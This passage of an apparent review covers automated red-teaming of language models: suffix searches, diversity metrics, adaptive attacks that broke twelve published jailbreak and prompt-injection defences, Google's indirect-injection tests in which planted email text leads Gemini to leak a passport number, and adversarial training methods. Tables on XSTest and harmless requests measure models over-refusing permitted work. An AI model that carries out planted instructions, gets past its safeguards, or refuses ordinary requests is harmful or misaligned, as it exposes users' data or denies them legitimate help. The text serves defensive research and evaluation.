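Zymet and colleagues also report a 93% attack success rate against Llama 3 70B on HarmBench's requests, compared with 67% for the best rival method. This comparison is weaker evidence than their own test against random selection, because their method could make up to 150 attempts per request and they took the rival methods' scores from another paper.

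### Many short searches or one long search

Ordinary GCG searches for a universal suffix by refining a single candidate for 500 rounds, and an unlucky early choice can leave it stuck in a poor region of the search space. BOSS, a method from Xiao and colleagues, spreads the same 500 rounds across several candidates. It runs ten searches of 30 rounds each, continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 rounds each, and then picks the best one.

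BOSS judges suffixes by their average loss over the 20 training requests, with extra weight on the average for the half with the highest losses. It also discards suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests. Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2 on four requests, and suffix B has 0.8 on all four. A has the lower overall average, 0.7 against 0.8, but its worst half averages 1.2, against 0.8 for B. If a loss below 1 is enough for success, A works on three requests and B on all four.

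With suffixes optimised on Llama 2, BOSS raised GCG's attack success rate on that model from 44% to 79%, and its average on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. Two improved versions of GCG gained between 12 and 17 percentage points on the other models.

Part of the gain comes from the new selection rule rather than from running more searches. When Xiao and colleagues used the rule only to choose which suffixes to continue, the average on the other models was 57.0%, and when they used it only to choose the final suffix, the average was 66.6%. In a separate test with a fixed total of 500 rounds, several starting searches did better than one, but more than about ten didn't help further. The two effects are hard to separate because more searches also give the rule more suffixes to choose from.

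Some of the other results need checking. The search time fell from 471 minutes to 195, which is hard to explain if both methods run the same number of rounds. Tests with a second source model showed similar gains, but the caption of the results table describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

This kind of breadth also has little to do with how many different failures an attack finds. BOSS explores many suffixes but keeps only one. A survey of failures would keep every suffix that works and check whether any exploit different weaknesses.

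### How to measure diversity

Measures of text overlap count the words or phrases that prompts share, so they detect near-copies but miss paraphrases. "Does the buffet car sell pineapple?" and "Which tropical fruit can I buy on board?" have no words in common, yet both could lead a model to mention pineapple by asking what passengers can buy on the train.

Embedding distance handles paraphrases better, but an attacker can raise it without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues penalised length because their attacker raised the distance by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. They also noticed that the novelty-rewarded attacker's prompts scored fairly well for diversity but looked much alike to a human reader. Yun and colleagues found that the GFlowNet attacker's prompts had a high average distance but were concentrated in a few categories of harm.

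Averaging the distance over all pairs of prompts can also give a higher score to an attacker that found two kinds of attack than to one that found ten. Suppose 100 prompts fall into two groups of 50 near-copies, and the distance between the groups is 1. The average distance is 0.51. If the prompts instead fall into ten groups of ten near-copies, with a distance of 0.5 between any two groups, the average is 0.45.

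Counting categories avoids this. Yun and colleagues used a classifier to assign each prompt to a category of harm, then calculated the share of prompt pairs in which the two prompts belong to different categories. But the result depends on the list of categories. Ten different tactics for getting the same kind of harmful answer count as one, and a new kind of harm has to go into an existing category. Zymet and colleagues instead report the number of different requests, which can overcount because two wordings of the same request count twice.

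Useless variety can also raise the score on any of these measures. Random text would score very high, so testers should measure diversity only among successful attacks and report the success rate too. They also need to compare attackers after the same number of attempts, since a longer run usually finds more categories.

### Failures that nobody has found

All these measures describe only the attacks that have been found. If an attacker finds the same four weaknesses in a model that has four and in a model that has forty, the overlap, distances and category counts will be identical, although the attacker has found all of the first model's weaknesses and a tenth of the second's.

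An attacker may stop finding new failures before it has found them all. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, diversity stopped rising after about five rounds, and they concluded that a few rounds are enough to cover the range of attacks. The plateau could also mean that their attacker had reached its own limits. In addition, failures that the judge doesn't recognise earn the attacker no reward and aren't counted.

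Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two independent samples, and the same method can estimate how many kinds of failure a model has. If one attacker finds 20 kinds, another finds 10, and 5 appear in both lists, the estimate is 20 × 10/5 = 40 kinds in total. The two attackers have found 25 of them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the attackers are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Real attackers often start from similar language models and learn from the same judge, so they tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. This overlap makes the survey look more complete than it is. With 8 failures in common instead of 5, the estimate falls to 25 kinds, of which the attackers have already found 22. A second attacker can prove that the first missed something, as Active Attacks did with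 the GFlowNet attacker, but not that the two together have found every failure.

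## Testing defences with automated attacks

When attackers keep finding failures, developers add defences, such as changing the prompt, training the model further, or having a second model check its inputs and outputs. An automated attack can show that such a defence fails, but not that it works, because a failed search may only mean that the attacker was too weak.

### What success and failure prove

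A single genuine success proves that a defence can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. But the attack must use only the access that the defence assumes an attacker has. If a developer claims that passengers typing into a chat box can't get the railway assistant to mention pineapple, an attack that edits the system prompt doesn't refute the claim.

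A failed attack supports a much narrower conclusion. Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts on the assistant and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1%. With n failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success.

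A rate below that limit can still matter. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of failing all 300 times, so the test would usually miss the weakness. Over 5,000 attempts, the same attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten near-identical versions of each of 30 prompts, they may provide little more information than 30 independent attempts, and the limit would rise to about 10%.

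Above all, the limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. Another attacker might ask about the buffet car and succeed nine times out of ten. Even the first attacker may do better with a larger budget if it learns from its failures, because its later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first 300. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation cannot prove a defence secure and can only fail to prove it broken. Such a failure is stronger evidence for the defence the harder the testers tried to break it.

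### Image defences that hid their gradients

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had learned years earlier that a defence can pass a standard test without making a model secure. Their test was a gradient attack that changes an image in many small steps, and some new defences seemed to withstand it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifier was still easy to fool but the attacker could no longer use its gradient to find out how.

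The defences made gradients less useful to attackers in several ways. Some processed the image with a step that had no usable derivative. Others added randomness, so a single gradient was a poor guide to the classifier's average behaviour. A third group passed the image through a network many times in succession, which made the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues replaced missing derivatives with approximations and averaged random gradients over many samples. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partially. A classifier with adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the researchers found no sign that its gradients were obscured.

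They also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that an attacker without the gradient does better than an attacker with it, although extra information should never hurt. Another is that random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses. A third is that the search sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Results like these suggest that the search is broken, so its failure to find errors is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

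### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Many researchers still tested their own defences badly, often because they chose poor settings for the attack. In response, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every defence. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label, and the fourth is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

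The two gradient attacks use different loss functions because the usual one can fail when a classifier's scores are very large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it brings the confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published defence with almost no usable gradient and got a much more accurate test result just by dividing its scores by a constant. Their new loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so any such constant cancels out.

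They ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For one classifier, the reported accuracy was 52.4%:

| Attack on this classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| Smallest change | 79.3% |
| Gradient, usual loss | 40.0% |
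| Gradient, new loss | 32.3% |
| Random search | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 18.5% |

A tester who used only the smallest-change attack would have found no weakness. The random search did better than the gradient attacks, one of the warning signs from 2018.

*RobustBench* (2020) then used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. Developers can tune their defences to a fixed test, so the leaderboard's organisers also invited outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack.

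Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* why passing a standard test isn't enough. They broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Language models have no agreed equivalent of AutoAttack. The agent-written algorithms from *Claudini* could serve as a minimum test for defenders who allow white-box access, and Indirect Harmfulness Optimization could become a standard attack that doesn't need gradients. But Nasr and colleagues found their own automated attacks less reliable than the standard attacks on image models, and warn developers not to treat any such attack as a target to beat.

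### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers usually test such defences with a fixed set of attack strings, or with weak optimisers that ignore how the defence works. The twelve defences belong to four families:

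| Family | How it is meant to work | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks untrusted text, repeats the user's request after it, or adds an optimised string | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist injections or harmful requests | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
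| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

The researchers used four kinds of attacker but did not run all four against every defence. They ran the gradient method GCG only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a model without safety training tried an attack, received the reply and a score, and revised the attack, for up to five rounds. It went through 32 of these sessions per case, and GRPO updated its weights across sessions.

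The search attacker's weights stayed fixed. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts with their results and wrote new versions, which a critic model scored from 1 to 10. The program stored the best attempts in an archive sorted by length and diversity, much like the grid in Rainbow Teaming. It stopped after at most 800 queries. The human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

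The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the section of each paper that explains how the defence works. This automated part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do, but people still had to write a separate scoring function for each defence.

These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a static benchmark. The reinforcement learning attack had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench's requests and succeeded in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attack redirected the model to a different task, which the model then performed with more than 80% accuracy.

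### Static and adaptive results side by side

The most useful comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while planted text tries to divert it. Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's own static attack and their adaptive search on the same 80 cases, using two 2025 models. The last column shows how much ordinary work Gemini completed with each defence in place:

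| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
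| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who relied on it might have credited any of these defences with complete protection. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model.

Some defences in the table helped a little. Spotlighting had almost no effect on Gemini but reduced the adaptive ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise the ASR on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Part of that protection may therefore come from flagging harmless text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would last if PIGuard were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

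The tests did not include one kind of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack is bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. This protection comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on which attackers the developer has tried. However, it suits only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

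### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues compared the human attackers with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The gap arose partly because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and one success by any of them was enough, whereas the search had a single run with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are a good reason to use both methods, since a crowd of people found weaknesses that one automated run missed, but they don't show that a typical expert beats a typical search. OpenAI has since reported better results for GPT-Red than for human red-teamers.

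### Why the figures don't rank the defences

The 96% figure for Meta-SecAlign counts planted instructions that an agent carried out, while the 100% figure for Circuit Breakers counts harmful answers to a user. The attackers, benchmarks and budgets also differed, so these results do not show that Meta-SecAlign is safer.

Judge errors can also inflate success rates. For Circuit Breakers, the attacker's score included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, so the 100% success rate may include false successes like those Limbach and colleagues found with this defence. The AgentDojo figures are more reliable in this respect because a program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action.

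Even results from the same competition can mislead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of human submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had, since the filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

### How Google tested Gemini

Developers have begun to run adaptive attacks on their own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains planted text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that passes private data, such as the user's passport number, to the attacker.

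The attacker doesn't know the passport number or the rest of the conversation, so it has to find one text that works in many conversations. The researchers optimise the text on one set of invented conversations and measure its ASR on 500 others. They use three main attacks: a version of TAP, an attacker model that gets advice from a critic model, and a random search over tokens. The last two also use the target's output probabilities.

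TAP's usual evaluator rates replies on a scale, but Gemini either makes the function call the attacker wants or doesn't. Shi and colleagues therefore measured progress instead by counting how many edits would turn Gemini's reply into that call. A call with the right function but the wrong data scores better than an unrelated reply, so the search can build on it.

Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create. The researchers tested eight defences against all three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed against the undefended model, but in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that in these eight cases the defence, like the image defences, gave the search a poor signal but remained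 vulnerable. Testers should therefore also try attacks developed without the defence.

For Gemini 2.5, the company added successful attacks to the training data. The researchers first tested the new model with 1,799 stored prompts, and their success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18%. They then ran fresh attacks against the new model. The attacker's goal in these tests was to get the passport number:

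| ASR of fresh attacks | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacker with critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random token search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training reduced the ASR in every row, by an average of 47 percentage points. But TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test, which used a function absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with the stored prompts.

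The attacks written in ordinary language lost less of their strength than the random token search. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability is partly responsible, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better. A developer can't assume that a more capable model is safer, and has to repeat the tests for each version.

### Limited budgets and imperfect layers

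Defenders can reply that real attackers don't have the time, access or money that researchers give their attackers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a similar argument about image classifiers. It says AutoAttack's default setting changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. However, AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so this is a static test of the detectors, and an attacker who knew about them might do much better.

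A stronger version of the reply is that a determined attacker will get through, so defences should be judged by how much harder they make the attack. Shi and colleagues expect that combining adversarial training with defences outside the model will force attackers to use more resources and methods that are easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they reject the idea that adding more of them solves the problem.

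The AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how much work defences add for an attacker. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard to 46. On GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 queries without a defence and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the difference. If an attack costs $10 to develop, though, a defence that triples the cost raises it to only $30. That may deter someone who wants to attack one person once, but not someone who can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

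Extra training doesn't always make attacks take more queries either. In Google's email test, the attacker with a critic needed 1,560 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, up from 540 on Gemini 2.0. But the number for TAP in the calendar test fell from 4,320 to 2,160. The best attack on the newer model was usually weaker, so these counts don't show how many queries an equally successful attack would need. They do show that a lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean a longer search, so a developer who claims to have made attacks take more effort should measure both ASR and query counts.

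How much a second layer of defence adds depends on whether both layers fail on the same attacks. If two filters each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second filter adds nothing. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that both layers miss.

The evidence on real combinations is mixed. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), an early study of image classifiers, found that combining weak defences gave little more protection against adaptive attacks than each gave alone. Shi and colleagues got a better result when they warned Gemini in the prompt not to reveal private information. With TAP in the calendar test, the ASR was 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 without the warning, 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with it, and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 with it.

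This is a large improvement on training alone, but most of it came from the warning, and the comparison covers only one scenario. The warning can also get in the way, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Imperfect layers of defence can still be worth having, as long as the developer doesn't claim that they make the system immune.

Query limits and monitoring may hinder a real attacker more than the model's own resistance does. Google's tests assumed neither was in place. An outsider who needs thousands of queries may reach the limit and be detected, as when OpenAI suspended the account of researchers who were training an attacker against its models. But these safeguards are useless against an attacker who develops an attack on an open model and successfully transfers it to the target. A developer who relies on query limits should state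 how many queries are allowed and report the ASR for that number.

### What developers report at release

Developers publish a new model's safety results in an accompanying document called a system card. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It repeated this statement three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

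That is a careful way to report a failed search, because it doesn't claim that no such jailbreak exists. How reassuring it is depends on who searched, with what access and for how long. In both cases, Anthropic also gave its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests a wider safety margin than it would otherwise have chosen, which in effect allowed for attacks that its tests had missed. For Fable 5.1, it acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests as a result.

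Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the system card. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal weaknesses that they would hide, but it is less representative of what an outsider would face than testing the whole product.

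OpenAI tests its own models, including GPT-5.6, with GPT-Red, but other attacks may succeed where GPT-Red fails. Outside testers can reduce the risk that a developer overlooks the weaknesses of its own attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that external evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested the model before its release.

### The legal duty in the European Union

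The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These requirements have applied since August 2025.

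The article doesn't name any attacks, set a minimum budget or specify an ASR that a model must stay below. Until the EU has a harmonised standard, providers can rely on codes of practice to show that they comply. The testing required therefore depends largely on what counts as the state of the art. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues and of Google's own researchers, a provider would find it hard to argue that a fixed set of old attack prompts is enough.

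The requirement to document the tests may be as important as the requirement to run them. A regulator learns almost nothing from a bare statement that a model withstood adversarial testing. With a record of the attackers, their access, their budgets and the number of independent attempts, the regulator can work out how high each attacker's success rate could still be and ask which other attackers the provider should have tried.

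## Adversarial training on generated attacks

A developer whose model fails these tests can train it on the attacks that worked. But those attacks become outdated as training changes the model, and others may succeed instead. Adversarial training therefore alternates between attacking the current version of the model, called the defender, and updating its weights.

### The min–max objective

For image classifiers, researchers write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

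min over θ of E[ max over a of L(θ, x, a) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, a for an attack from a permitted set, L for the model's loss on the attacked input, and E for the average over the training data. The inner step finds the attack that raises the loss most, and the outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on that attack. In practice the inner search stops early, so the model learns to resist the worst attack found, which may not be the worst in the permitted set.

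For a language model, the inner step usually minimises the token-forcing loss of a chosen forbidden reply h. The outer step then lowers a sum of three losses, which *HarmBench* used in its own training method:

−log p(s | x, a) − log(1 − p(h | x, a)) − log p(g | z)

The first term, the toward loss, falls as the safe reply s becomes more likely under attack. The second, the away loss, falls as the forbidden reply becomes less likely. The third, the utility loss, uses an ordinary request z and a good answer g. Without this term, the defender could do very well on the first two by refusing everything.

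Suppose an attack gives the railway assistant a 0.5 probability of the forbidden reply about pineapples and a 0.2 probability of refusing. The toward loss is 1.61 and the away loss is 0.69. The assistant answers a timetable question properly with a probability of 0.6, so the utility loss is 0.51 and the total is 2.81. An update then raises the probability of refusing the attack to 0.8 and cuts that of the forbidden reply to 0.05, but it also makes the assistant refuse timetable questions, so the probability of a proper answer falls to 0.05. The total rises to 3.27, so training moves away from this solution. If the probability of a proper timetable answer had stayed at 0.6, the total would have fallen to 0.79.

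### R2D2 and its pool of stored attacks

GCG, the obvious choice for the inner step, takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a training run with 500 updates and eight attacks per update would spend nearly eight weeks generating its 4,000 attacks on one data-centre graphics card.

*HarmBench* reduced this computation with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. Before each update, the program draws eight attacks from the pool, improves each with five GCG steps against the current defender, and trains on the results. The weights change little between updates, so an old attack is usually a good starting point for a new one. Over the run, each attack is drawn about 22 times and gets about 110 GCG steps. Every 50 updates, the program resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks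 varied. The run took 16 hours on eight cards, or 128 card-hours.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of cases against the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B. It succeeded in 31.8% of cases against Llama 2 7B, which had been one of the hardest open models to attack. The training helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and the researchers concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

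### Continuous attacks on the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search over tokens altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes the embeddings directly and never converts them back to text:

1. Convert the tokens of a harmful request into embeddings.
2. Compute how the log-probability of the forbidden reply would change if each embedding moved slightly.
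3. Move every component of every embedding a small step in the direction that makes the forbidden reply more likely. If an embedding has moved further than a limit ε from its starting point, bring it back within the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Update the weights with the toward and away losses on the perturbed request and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.

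The limit ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. In the five-word vocabulary used earlier to explain GCG, the average length is about 3.5, so a 5% limit is about 0.18. The embedding of "station" at (1, 1) can move to (1.1, 1.1), but the nearest other word, "juice" at (2, 2), is 1.41 away. The attack therefore searches points close to the original request, none of which corresponds to another text.

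CAT uses log p(h | x, a) as its away loss, which falls without limit as the forbidden reply becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to limit how far training could lower this loss or the toward loss. They also tried the away loss from R2D2 but could not find a version that was both robust and useful.

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the defender under attack with the original model, whose probabilities p₀ it computes on the unperturbed request:

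m = log[p(s | x, a) / p₀(s | x)] − log[p(h | x, a) / p₀(h | x)]

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

Suppose the original railway assistant refuses with a probability of 0.6 and gives the forbidden reply with a probability of 0.1. Under attack, the defender gives each reply a probability of 0.3, so m is −1.79. If β is 0.25, the target for m is 2 and the loss is 14.4. Training can bring the loss to almost zero by raising the probability of refusal to 0.8 and lowering that of the forbidden reply to 0.018. Raising m above 2 would increase the loss again, which helps keep the defender close to the original model.

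CAT made two open models, Gemma and Zephyr, more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although the training used none of these attacks. PAIR still often succeeded on Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini after CAT, but no attack in the main comparison succeeded on Phi-3-mini after CAPO. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations, robustness did not improve, so the gain came from the perturbations and not just from extra training on refusals. A single large attack step worked about as well as ten small ones but reduced usefulness slightly more.

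### How much computation continuous attacks save

Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the model:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack (forward / backward) | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

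One attack in R2D2 takes 128.5 times as many passes as one in the continuous methods. The paper also reports that R2D2's full training takes 299 times as many passes, which is the ratio of its total to CAPO's. The total for CAT is hard to reconcile with the other rows, since 780 updates with 64 attacks of 20 passes each would come to almost a million passes.

The figures in the R2D2 column also look too high. The column lists 2,000 updates, but *HarmBench* describes 500. At the listed speed, 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours on one GPU, instead of the reported 128. *MixAT* (2025), which tested a rival method, reports that CAT took 13.3 GPU-hours on Zephyr. By that measure, CAT needs about a tenth of the compute R2D2 does, which is still a large enough saving for a small research group to do adversarial training.

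### Perturbing activations and rewriting requests

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the perturbation from the embeddings to activations deeper in the model, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model into two parts. The first turns the text into activations, and the second turns those into a reply. The attacker makes a bounded change to the activations, using the gradient to steer the model towards an undesirable answer. The outer step trains the model to give the desirable answer anyway. These changes can disrupt information the model has already computed about a request, but they may be ones that no prompt could produce.

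*MixAT* instead brings real text back into training. In half the training batches, it replaces the request with a version rewritten with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs CAT's attack on the embeddings of the new wording. In the other half, it runs the attack on the embeddings of the original request. The model therefore trains on perturbations around many different texts.

The researchers compared these methods on Zephyr, using 40 HarmBench requests and seven kinds of attack. The first column counts a request as broken if any of the seven attacks succeeded. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the model answered, out of 40 simple questions (Harmless) and 250 requests designed to expose over-refusal (XSTest).

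| Training method | Any attack | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Harmless answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 30% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 70% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| LAT, more robust version | 52.5% | 30% | 27.5% | 20% | 45% | 38.4% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
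| MixAT | 15% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

Training on rewritten requests protected against persuasion but left GCG with a 55% success rate, while CAT did roughly the opposite. MixAT, which applies CAT's perturbations to the rewritten text, protected against both. It also worked better than training on the two kinds of attack separately, with attacks succeeding on 15% of requests instead of 22.5%. GCG remained its main weakness, which adding a small share of GCG attacks to the training largely removed, but this raised the training time from about two hours to 16.

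With only 40 requests, each accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The results also depend on how researchers run an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against CAT on Zephyr and 40% against R2D2, the reverse of the order in the table.

The table may rank LAT too low. The *MixAT* researchers had to train it on Zephyr themselves and found it hard to tune, and the version shown fell to about the level of guessing on multiple-choice tests. On Llama 3, they could test a model released by LAT's developers. For 40% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against that model, compared with 25% for MixAT, but the LAT model also answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, compared with 40% for MixAT.

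### Fixed attacks and attacks made during training

Generating the attacks once, before training starts, takes the least compute, but those attacks target only the original model's weaknesses. Attacks generated during training can be adapted to the model as it changes.

*HarmBench* cites an earlier experiment in which training on a fixed set of harmful prompts failed to make a model robust. The MixAT researchers made a more direct comparison by generating all the attacks against the original model and keeping the rest of the training the same. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for ordinary MixAT on Zephyr, but its main table gives 15%.) Training on a fixed set was still much better than no adversarial training, which left the share at 100% for Zephyr and 90% for Llama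 3.

Not all attacks in the training loop need much compute. MixAT's rewritten requests take little compute to produce, and the embedding attack adapts them to the current defender. R2D2 needs more compute to adapt its attacks because every change has to be a real token. New attack text could also come from a trained attacker that keeps learning alongside the defender.

### Why resistance to impossible inputs can carry over to text

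CAT's results are surprising because its training inputs don't correspond to any real text and are much closer to the original request than real attacks are. A model that resists changes of up to 0.18 to the embedding of "station" is not guaranteed to resist an attack that replaces the word with "juice".

One plausible reason that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks is that both aim to raise the probability of a compliant reply and may disturb the model in similar ways. If training makes that probability less sensitive to changes in every direction around a request, GCG also has a weaker gradient to follow. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses that embedding attacks and GCG reached on different versions of Gemma. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation gives with only four data points, so this evidence is promising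 but limited.

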